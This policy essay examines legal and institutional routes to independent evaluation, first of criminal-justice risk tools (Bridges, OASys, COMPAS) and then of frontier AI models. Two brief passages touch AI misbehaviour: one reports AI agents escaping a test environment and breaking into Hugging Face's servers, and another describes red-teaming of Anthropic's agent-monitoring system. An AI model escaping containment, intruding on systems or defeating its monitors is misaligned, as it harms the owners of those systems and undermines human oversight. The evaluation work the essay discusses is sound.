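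Idaho's law goes further than a UK information request because it covers the builder's own material and removes the need to argue about commercial harm each time. An evaluator can also use it without a defendant's help. Its main weakness is that it covers only pretrial tools, so a company could sell Idaho an open pretrial tool and a secret sentencing tool. The right to inspect documents also does not guarantee that the documents are good, and an evaluator may learn only that the builder never tested the tool on people in Idaho.

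### Purchase contracts

Before signing a contract for a risk tool, a buyer can ask for useful terms such as the right to run test cases on the live software, notice of every change to it, access to stored scores, and permission to pass all of this to an independent evaluator. The contract should also prevent the supplier from vetoing publication of the results. Public bodies often fail to secure such terms, as the Metropolitan Police's complaints about vendors and the Scottish tender for LS/CMI support suggest.

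The main drawback for an evaluator is that the buyer holds the rights. In English law, an outsider can enforce a term only if the contract gives them that right or is meant to benefit them, and the contract must identify them by name or description. A contract could therefore give access to "any university researcher whom the force appoints", but the force would still choose the researcher. A contract also cannot override the Freedom of Information Act, so even if the supplier marks a document "confidential", the public body must still decide whether an exemption applies.

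Negotiating such terms takes money and effort, and a supplier may charge more or withdraw. A police force therefore needs a reason to insist on them, which the courts provided in 2020.

### Bridges and the buyer's duty to check

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The force used cameras to scan people in public places and compared their faces with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. It deployed the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned some 500,000 faces. The software, NeoFace Watch, came from the Japanese company NEC.

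One of Bridges's arguments concerned the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. He argued that the force had never properly considered whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. The lower court rejected this, partly because nobody had shown that this particular software was biased. The Court of Appeal replied in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that this reasoning "put the cart before the horse". The duty exists so that public bodies find out about such problems, and a body that has not looked for them cannot rely on the lack of evidence.

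The force gave three answers. The first was that officers checked every match before acting on it. The judges replied that people also make mistakes when identifying faces, and that checking individual matches does not reveal whether the software is biased.

Its second answer was an officer's analysis of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. False alerts made up 66% of the alerts for men and 82% of those for women. The officer attributed many of the women's false alerts to two people on the watchlist whose faces had unusually generic features, and he saw no sign of bias. But the analysis left out everyone who walked past without triggering an alert, because the software had immediately deleted their data to protect their privacy.

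The false positive rate here is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the software wrongly flags. Nobody can calculate it without knowing how many such people the cameras scanned. The officer counted 84 false alerts for women and 124 for men, but nobody can tell from these counts which group had the higher rate. If the cameras scanned 100,000 women and 200,000 men who were not on the watchlist, the rates would be 0.084% for women and 0.062% for men. If they scanned 200,000 women and 100,000 men, the rates would be 0.042% for women and 0.124% for men.

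Finally, the force relied on assurances from NEC. Paul Roberts, a manager in the NEC group, said that the company had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not give the exact make-up, scale or sources of the data because they were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias.

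The judges found that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex. They did not decide which of the two experts was right. They accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but the police could not delegate the duty, and NEC's commercial interests did not release them from it. The duty applied even though the force was only running a trial.

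This means that a force that cannot find out whether a product is biased may be acting unlawfully if it uses it, so it has to act when a supplier refuses to disclose information. It could persuade the supplier to share the information in confidence, commission an independent test, buy a different product or do without one. A supplier that refuses to cooperate therefore risks losing the sale. *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) concludes that public bodies cannot escape the duty by contracting the work out, and that a non-expert analysis or a manufacturer's general assurances may not be enough to meet it.

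For an evaluator, though, the ruling has large gaps. NEC was not a party to the case and did not have to reveal anything to the police or the public. The duty concerns how a public body makes decisions, so a force could in principle investigate, find some bias and still go ahead, though other parts of equality law might stop it. The duty covers discrimination but not accuracy in general, and it gives outside evaluators no right to carry out the verification or see the results. The court's remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully on this ground and two others, concerning privacy and data protection.

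The Court of Appeal also did not settle what a force must do if the supplier refuses its request and no good test is possible. It held that the duty requires only reasonable steps, but also that commercial secrecy does not excuse a failure to meet it. This conflict may be rare in practice, because a force can usually test outputs without seeing the training data. Testing the software on people whose identities are already known would also show bias more directly than the training data would, since software trained on a balanced set of faces can still make more mistakes with one group.

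Maxwell and Tomlinson compare Bridges with *Ewert v Canada* (2018), in which Canada's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a different duty. Jeffery Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged tools for assessing psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and validated the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Canadian law required the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. The court held that the service had broken this duty by failing to research the tools, although Ewert had not proved that they were wrong about him or about Indigenous prisoners in general. The case matters for evaluators because a duty of accuracy covers a wider range of faults than an equality duty does.

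A Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system for detecting benefit fraud, breached the right to private life. The government would not disclose how the system worked, so the court could not tell whether SyRI discriminated. The court counted this unresolved risk against the government in its ruling.

### What the law requires of frontier AI developers

Frontier developers have mostly given outside evaluators access by agreement. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test models before release on terms that the developer accepts, and these can leave little time for testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who rely on such agreements can ask for more time but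 cannot insist on it.

Newer laws and codes go further, but most regulate what the developer must do or publish without giving the evaluator a right to information.

| Law, code or arrangement | What it requires on outside evaluation | Does an evaluator get an enforceable right? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with government institutes | Whatever the developer accepts | Not by law |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, with exceptions | No; the European Commission oversees compliance |
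| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must describe how they use third parties | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers must describe how they use third parties | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Large developers must hire an independent auditor each year and give it access | Partly: the auditor is entitled to access, but only the state's Attorney General can enforce this |
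| US pre-release review, since June 2026 | Developers may submit new models to the government | No |

The EU's Code of Practice is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.5, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), obliges signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the access that signatories must give these evaluators, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. According to the same summary, a developer does not need an external evaluator if its model is as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed.

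The first exception could let a developer skip external evaluation by comparing a new model with an old one that no outsider ever evaluated. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the new model must score no higher than an older "safe reference model" on quick tests of the relevant abilities, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no change that would materially increase the risk. But the reference model can be one that went on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025, provided that the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The exception is unlikely to cover a developer's most capable new model, which will usually outscore its predecessors, but is more likely to cover smaller and cheaper models.

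The Code also requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think this could mean anything from submitting prompts to full white-box access, depending on whether the developer follows current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Developers do not have to sign the Code, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways.

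The Commission's own powers are stronger. According to the same overview, it can demand information and access to models from 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts have legal backing, much as statutory auditors do, but the Commission decides whether to investigate and whom to appoint.

California and New York both require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a "self-described policy commitment" and contrasts it with a duty to undergo an audit. Such a description may commit a developer to little. Anthropic's existing framework provides for external evaluation "as appropriate",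 and OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

A duty to describe can still help an evaluator because it creates a public claim that someone can check, though a vaguer claim leaves less to check. If a developer promises outside testing before every major release and then releases a model without it, outsiders can see that it broke its promise.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Some of its duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, apply to every company that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power. The audit duty applies only to those companies whose revenues, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an auditor every year. The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably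 necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the Act.

The developer may set security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or restricting note-taking. These rules may be reasonable for sensitive material, but they could make it hard for the auditor to support a critical finding later. The Act does not specify what happens if the rules prevent a proper audit. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer under the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An obstructed auditor can describe the obstruction in the report or complain to the state.

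The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, risk assessments and published reports, and examines its internal controls, but does not have to test a model. A developer could follow a weak framework faithfully and still pass. The iTrechter audit was similarly limited, as it established a good deal about how the police managed the algorithm but not whether the algorithm worked.

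Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state may also request the report, subject to the same redactions. If officials obtain an unredacted copy or the auditor's working papers, the Act exempts these from freedom of information requests. Journalists and academics will therefore be unable to get the underlying evidence through the audit, though they can get it for a pretrial tool in Idaho.

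In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. Because the review is voluntary and the government runs it, it gives independent evaluators no right of access. A binding federal rule could matter more. Illinois's Act lets developers follow a federal standard in place of the state's only if the federal standard requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

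### Could a buyer's duty work for frontier models?

Governments now buy frontier models as well as regulating them, so a duty like the one in Bridges might also give evaluators access to models that governments use. Part of that duty already applies in Great Britain, where a probation service that uses a language model to summarise interviews has the same equality duty as a police force that uses facial recognition. The service should find out whether the summaries are worse for some groups, and it can do so by testing the product on recordings, without the developer's help.

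The equality duty would not require the service to check whether the model deceives its users or helps them build weapons. That would take a new law, which could, for example, forbid public bodies from using a frontier model until they had satisfied themselves, directly or through independent verification, that it met specified safety standards. Ewert suggests that courts could apply such a duty beyond discrimination, as long as the law states clearly what the buyer has to check.

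Bargaining power is a bigger obstacle. NEC was selling a specialised product, and police forces are important customers for it. A frontier developer sells to the whole world, so losing one force in Wales would barely affect its revenue. The force might also be buying from a reseller, or using a product such as Microsoft's Copilot that can run on another company's model, and the seller may not have the information the force needs. A national government that bought for all its departments together would have a better chance of getting access, especially if it wrote the same access terms into every contract and required resellers to obtain them from the developer.

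Joint buying would also spare dozens of public bodies from running the same tests. Bridges allows for independent verification, so a body such as the AI Security Institute could evaluate the model once and share the results. Each public body would still have to consider whether those results covered its own use, because it cannot delegate the duty. For example, a probation service could learn almost nothing about the summaries a model writes for it from a finding that the model resists requests for help with weapons.

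The duty is also ongoing. NEC typically released a new version of its algorithm about once a year, which gave a force time to test each one. Frontier models and their instructions change much more often, sometimes without the customer noticing. Buyers would need a right to advance notice of changes, and perhaps a right to stay on the old version until someone had tested the new one.

A buyer's duty would be least useful for risks that arise inside the developer. Charnock, Williams and colleagues stress that these risks depend on how the company uses and supervises its own models. A police force has no obvious need to know whether Anthropic or OpenAI monitors the agents that work on its research, and a court would probably not treat finding this out as a reasonable step before buying a transcription service. A government could still make access to this information a condition of a large contract,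 but it would be using its spending power to regulate the company. The condition would also bind only developers that wanted the contract.

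## Choosing and paying an independent evaluator

The organisation whose system is being tested often chooses and pays the evaluator. A firm that earns much of its income from one developer has a reason not to upset it, and the hope of future work can have much the same effect even if the current fee is safe. An organisation that selects its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, or one without the skill to find much. Unpaid evaluators still need data or a model to test, and whoever controls those can refuse them next time. Some evaluators also built the tool they are testing, so a bad result would damage their own reputation and perhaps their royalties.

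There is good evidence that industry-funded medical trials are more likely to report positive results. In risk assessment, most of the evidence concerns who wrote a study rather than who paid for it.

### Designers' tests of their own tools

In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) asked whether nine widely used risk tools performed better when their designers took part in the research. They gathered 83 studies covering 104 samples and 30,165 people. Just under a third of them offended during a follow-up that averaged four and a half years. A designer of the tool was among the study's authors for 12 of the samples.

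The researchers measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. A tool that flagged people at random would score 1. The designers' studies averaged 6.22, and the independent ones averaged 3.08. If a tool flags half of the people who do not offend, a ratio of 3.08 means it flags about 75% of those who do, and a ratio of 6.22 means it flags about 86%.

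Part of this gap probably comes from differences between the tools. Two of the nine supplied 32 of the 92 independent samples and none of the designers' samples, and one of those two was designed to measure personality, not risk. Half of the designers' samples, but only 28% of the independent ones, involved tools that guide a professional's judgement instead of calculating a score. Those tools also did better in independent hands. If the two types are kept apart, the gap remains:

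| Type of tool | Designers' studies | Independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates a score | 5.38 | 2.56 |
| Guides professional judgement | 8.60 | 5.07 |

Neither of these gaps is statistically significant by itself, which is unsurprising with six designers' samples in each row. The overall result also depended on counting people rated "moderate" as flagged. When the researchers counted only "high" ratings, they found no clear difference. They also found no significant difference when they grouped translators, who often control a tool in their own country, with the designers. The study is decent evidence that authorship matters, but the true effect could easily be larger or smaller than a doubling.

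Designers may get better results for innocent reasons, such as training their assessors better and following the manual more closely, or they may leave disappointing results unpublished. Singh and colleagues could not tell which. The answer may not matter much to a probation service, because the independent figure is the better guide to what it should expect in either case. A busy office will not match results that depended on unusual care, and selective publication makes the designers' figures higher than any office will achieve.

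Readers of the original studies had little chance to make this adjustment. Designers or translators wrote or co-wrote 25 of the 83 studies, and none of the 25 disclosed this as a conflict of interest. At least six of the 16 journals involved had asked authors to disclose such conflicts.

Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether the authorship effect exists. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini, 2008) looked at three tools and found a correlation between score and reoffending of 0.37 in the designers' studies and 0.28 in independent ones. The difference persisted when they left out each tool's initial validation study. Two other reviews found no difference, but both were connected to tool designers. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had helped design two of the three tools, reanalysed the evidence on those two after adding unpublished studies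 and removing overlapping samples. The other review was a Master's thesis by Guy, whose supervisors had designed other risk tools. Singh and colleagues objected that neither review had properly tested whether the differences were significant.

The critics have interests as well. Seena Fazel, a co-author of the 2013 study, later helped develop OxRec, the Oxford tool that the Dutch probation service programmed wrongly. He also led a review, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, which covered 36 validation studies. In the larger independent studies, the tools ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender between 57% and 75% of the time. The reviewers reported that studies involving developers typically gave higher figures, but they did not test this difference formally, so the pattern adds only modest support to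 the 2013 result. They then gave OxRec as an example of a better-quality tool, citing a figure of 76%. That figure came from a study that Fazel had led, so the review's own findings should make readers wary of comparing it with the independent results.

The problem persists in newer areas such as violent extremism. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a systematic review, notes that the lead developer of TRAP-18, a commercial tool, is an author on most of its validation studies and may receive royalties. The reviewers stress that they do not suspect misconduct, and that developers often run the first studies because they know the tool best. Independent researchers then need funding to repeat those studies. According to Fazel and colleagues, funding for such work has come mostly from government agencies, many of which commission the tool's own developers.

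### OASys and the data behind it

The 2022 review found two eligible validation studies of OASys, both written by the system's developers. Together they covered 289,007 people, nearly half of everyone in the review. Samples this large keep chance errors small, but they don't remove any bias that comes from developers evaluating their own system.

Hamilton and Ugwudike (2023) wrote in *A 'black box' AI system has been influencing criminal justice decisions* that the government had gone more than two decades without giving outside scientists the data they would need to check how accurate OASys was. They knew of no independent evaluation, and they said the available figures on gender and ethnicity were old. One study of a 2007 sample had found the predictors less accurate for women and for people from ethnic minorities.

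The Ministry of Justice told The Conversation, which published the article, that "the appropriate bodies" had reviewed and scrutinised OASys, but gave no details. It also said that arranging outside access to sensitive information about offenders was complex, since an evaluation would need personal data such as ethnicity. It promised to release a dataset based on OASys within 12 months through the Data First programme.

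The ministry more or less kept that promise. The catalogue entry for the Ministry of Justice's *MoJ Data First Offender Assessment dataset* (2024) gives a release date of 8 August 2024, just over a year after the article. ADR UK's *New assessment data to give insights into complex needs of offenders* (2024) describes more than 1,100 variables from assessments between January 2011 and December 2023, including ethnicity, offending history and risk assessments. Researchers can link these records to data from courts, prisons and probation. ADR UK, which funds research on government data, also paid for the programme.

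An outside researcher could now probably run a serious test of the OASys predictors by comparing people's scores with their later court appearances. The results would not be exactly comparable with the ministry's own studies, which also count police cautions as reoffending. If the dataset contains every answer a formula needs, the researcher could also recalculate some scores to check for implementation errors.

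Researchers still need official accreditation and the ministry's approval for each project. They work in a secure service run by the Office for National Statistics, which checks results before releasing them. These precautions seem reasonable for records of addiction and sexual offending, but an evaluator who expects to criticise the ministry must first get its permission. The Ministry of Justice's *Data First* page also offers a synthetic version of the dataset, which has the same structure but contains no real people. Researchers can use it to prepare their code before they apply, but not to test how well OASys predicts.

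So far there is little sign that anyone has used the data for this purpose. In August 2026, ADR UK (2026) listed four funded projects using the linked justice data, on home curfews, violence against women and girls, cumulative disadvantage, and supervision after prison. The project on violence comes closest because it will compare outcomes across categories of assessed risk, but none of the four is described as a test of the predictors. Other researchers may be working on one. But opening the data has not by itself produced an independent evaluation, and a funder who wants one will probably have to commission it.

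### What a reader can check in the ministry's own study

In 2024 the ministry published a large validation study of its own, *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues), which followed 81,258 people who began community supervision in the second half of 2018. All seven authors worked for the ministry, and one of them, Philip Howard, had written the papers that introduced several of the predictors.

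The study reports unfavourable results for the ministry's tools. Among men with a history of sexual offending, 2.16% committed a proven contact sexual offence within two years. The predictor for these offences had estimated the odds at half the true level or less, so its predicted rate was about 1.1% at most. The study describes this miscalibration as "very large".

Readers can check some of the authors' judgements. The authors described OGRS3, the general reoffending predictor then in use, as well calibrated, although it predicted that about 49% of people would reoffend and 45% did. They had decided to treat such a gap as negligible unless the predicted and actual odds differed by 25% or more. That limit allows a tool to predict 50% when the true rate is 45%, which is roughly what the fourth version of OGRS, not yet in use, did. Someone with no stake in the result might have chosen a stricter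 limit, but because the authors published both the rates and the limit, readers can apply their own.

In the detailed results, OGRS3 did much worse for people already partway through their supervision, because it ignores the time they have spent without reoffending. It overestimated their reoffending by 17 percentage points in the "high" band and by more than 13 in the bands on either side. The summary table rates OGRS3 "well calibrated", but that rating refers to people who are just starting supervision.

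Readers must take other parts of the study on trust. They cannot see the individual records, so they cannot repeat the matching of assessments to police records. The authors thank external reviewers but do not name them, so readers cannot judge how independent the reviewers were. The researchers also appear to have calculated the scores themselves instead of using those that staff saw on screen. If so, the study would have missed a fault like the one in the Dutch version of OxRec.

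Between 2014 and 2021, the Risk of Serious Recidivism predictor helped determine whether the public probation service or a private company supervised a person. Craik and colleagues state that nobody had published anything on the tool's development or validation before their own study.

### Who pays the evaluators of frontier AI

Frontier developers test their own models as well, and many outside evaluators depend on them in one way or another.

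| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator may fear losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit, unpaid by the developer | Donors | The evaluator offers, the developer accepts | Access to models and staff |
| Contractor | The developer | The developer | The fee and the next contract |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government, with the developer's agreement | Access, and ministers' support |
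| Auditor required by law, as in Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Reappointment |

METR, the best-known non-profit of this kind, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Grants remove the most direct pressure to please developers, but a donor who worries about AI may prefer alarming results to dull ones, and grants seldom pay for enough staff to examine every major release.

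A contractor can be quicker and better resourced, and the developer can require particular skills. But a contractor with only one or two large customers cannot easily afford to lose either. Specialist laboratories that serve many industries, such as the National Physical Laboratory, which tests facial recognition for police forces, depend less on any one customer. Few organisations that understand frontier models have such a broad customer base.

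Government institutes depend on the developer's cooperation, though not on its money, and may answer to ministers who want the AI industry to grow. Mandatory audits strengthen a contractor's position somewhat, because the developer can no longer go without an auditor. However, the developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more accommodating one unless someone else approves the choice.

An evaluator can produce unwelcome findings even when the developer invited them. In March 2026, Anthropic let a METR employee spend three weeks trying to defeat part of its system for monitoring AI agents inside the company, and Charnock and colleagues report that this revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But when the developer decides whether and when to invite someone, outsiders don't learn when it chose not to. Charnock and colleagues therefore list assessments at the developer's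 discretion as one option, alongside regular assessments, assessments after an incident, and unannounced visits at the evaluator's discretion.

The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' own association, accepts that outside evaluation has a growing role, so the disagreement is mostly about who runs it. Developers have reasons to want to lead these arrangements. An evaluator on the premises takes up staff time and may see trade secrets unrelated to the assessment or uncover something that leads to a lawsuit. The developer also knows which systems are sensitive and which employees can explain them. These are good reasons for it to set security rules and appoint someone to coordinate the visit, but much weaker reasons for letting it choose the questions, or choose the evaluator without anyone else's approval.

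### Rules on conflicts of interest

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and using standard terms of engagement to make it harder for developers to shop around for a favourable auditor. It also proposes a mandatory cooling-off period for people who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. The paper calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

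Disclosure is the easiest of these to adopt, but the 25 studies without a single declaration show that researchers may omit it when journals request it but don't require it. Disclosure also leaves readers to guess how far to discount a result. A declaration should therefore state what proportion of the evaluator's income comes from the developer, whether the evaluator has bid for further work, whether its staff hold shares in the company, whether any of them helped build the model or the test, and whether it received free computing power.

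An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer may go easy on it. Cooling-off periods address this by making evaluators wait before taking a job there. But few people can do this work, and many of the best have worked at a frontier developer or might want to, so a ban of several years could badly shrink the supply of evaluators. A shorter wait, combined with a rule that nobody evaluates a system they worked on, would keep more of them available.

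Rotation has a similar drawback. In the United States, the lead partner on a public company's financial audit must step aside after five years, so that familiarity does not lead to leniency. Five years covers many generations of frontier AI models, but replacing the evaluating organisation every year would waste much of what it had learned about the developer's systems. It may be better to rotate the lead evaluator and keep the organisation, or to have a second evaluator repeat a sample of the work.

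Separating payment from selection would probably protect independence more than any of these. For example, developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body could use it to hire an evaluator for each developer. Developers would still bear the cost, but they could not reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. However, the public body would need enough expertise to choose well, and developers would lobby it. Brundage and colleagues want a separate non-profit to oversee auditors, with the government having final approval of its standards. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would give auditors a reason to be rigorous even if a client objected.

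Their paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would get more work if audits became standard. The case for private auditors over a larger government inspectorate therefore deserves some scrutiny from people outside the field. The authors' interest does not make the proposals wrong, and people who have done evaluations know where the pressure comes from.

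Evaluators have also started to set terms collectively. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has endorsed embedded assessments and published minimum conditions for their credibility. Charnock and colleagues want each evaluator and developer to agree in advance on access, the handling of sensitive information, independence and legal protection. A developer that refuses a request for information should give the evaluator a specific reason. Common conditions help because a developer can replace one demanding evaluator with a less demanding rival more easily than it can replace all the evaluators who insist on the same terms.

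### Whether staff can speak freely

An evaluator inside a company also depends on what the company's employees are willing to say, because they know which monitoring alerts nobody reads and which test results surprised people. If employees fear for their jobs, the evaluator may get only the documents it already knew to ask for.

This became an issue at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. In July, a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

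Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the two sides give different accounts. OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared or which policy they had broken.

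Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

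Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without knowing what the three shared. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee with permission to talk to an evaluator can still share something the permission did not cover. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, some of which may belong to other companies, and it has to be able to act if staff disclose them carelessly.

The effect on future evaluations depends only partly on who is right, though. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who has read both accounts knows that a colleague lost his job after dealing with METR, but not which dealings the company considered unacceptable. The safest course for that employee is to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. That would weaken the employee-like access that the three urged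 OpenAI to give independent evaluators, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised.

Staff of UK justice bodies are somewhat better protected. Employment law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to people or bodies on an official list, which includes the head of the National Audit Office and the Information Commissioner. A probation analyst who told the auditors that managers had concealed a faulty risk tool could often rely on this protection. It covers only reports of wrongdoing, so a frank answer to an evaluator's question may not be covered. METR has no comparable official status, so an employee who speaks to it depends much more on what the employer has agreed to.

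A developer and an evaluator could settle much of this before an assessment begins. Their agreement could specify which employees may speak to the evaluator and about what, and treat anything they disclose within those limits as authorised. In return, the evaluator would accept a duty of confidentiality. It could interview people without their managers present, and staff who were unsure whether they could share a document could ask a named person outside their chain of command. The developer could also promise to tell the evaluator if it disciplined anyone over these conversations, so that the evaluator could weigh this when deciding how far to trust what other staff said.

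## Testing without the supplier's help

An evaluator without such an agreement can still learn a good deal. Public records may show what happened to people after a tool scored them, those people can describe how staff used it, and anyone can buy access to most frontier models. The best-known example is a study of COMPAS, an American risk assessment tool, by journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. They never saw the full formula, which the supplier, Northpointe, kept secret. Soon after the study, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in the Loomis case that judges could consider COMPAS scores at sentencing.

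### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, reported that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the journalists reached that result:

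1. They chose Broward County in Florida, because it is large, it uses COMPAS when deciding whom to release before trial, and Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014.
2. They kept the 11,757 people whom the county had assessed before trial.
3. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county court clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Jail and prison records told them when each person had been free to reoffend.
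4. They counted a person as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count.
5. For the error rates, they dropped people with less than two years of records, which left 7,214. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

Matching by name can produce errors. The journalists checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% were wrong. The clerk's records also covered only one county, so the study would have missed new arrests elsewhere.

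| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated medium or high who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low. COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often and missed white reoffenders more often. It was also not very accurate overall. Given two defendants, it ranked their risk correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 68% in Northpointe's study. Only 20% of the people it flagged for violence were later arrested for a violent crime.

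Northpointe replied that its scores meant the same thing for both groups, because Black and white defendants with medium or high scores were about equally likely to reoffend. The last row of ProPublica's results roughly supports this. Flores and colleagues also defended COMPAS in a rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, and accused the journalists of faulty statistics.

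### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are linked by a simple identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool nevertheless flags.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
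- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.

It follows from counting the flags in a group of N people, of whom Np reoffend. The tool flags Np(1 − FNR) of those who reoffend, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 people. In the first group, 50% reoffend. The tool flags 390 of the 600 reoffenders and 260 of the 600 others, so its false positive rate is 43%. In the second group, 40% reoffend. The tool flags 312 of the 480 reoffenders and 208 of the 720 others, so its false positive rate is 29%. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share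 of reoffenders, but people who do not reoffend are much more likely to be flagged in the first group.

A designer could equalise the error rates instead, but then a flagged person's chance of reoffending would depend on their group. If the first group also had a false positive rate of 29%, with the same false negative rate, 69% of its flagged members would reoffend, compared with 60% in the second group. When base rates differ, no imperfect tool can have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups.

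In ProPublica's data from Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%. The actual false positive rates were 23% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants, so the difference in reoffending rates accounts for most of the gap.

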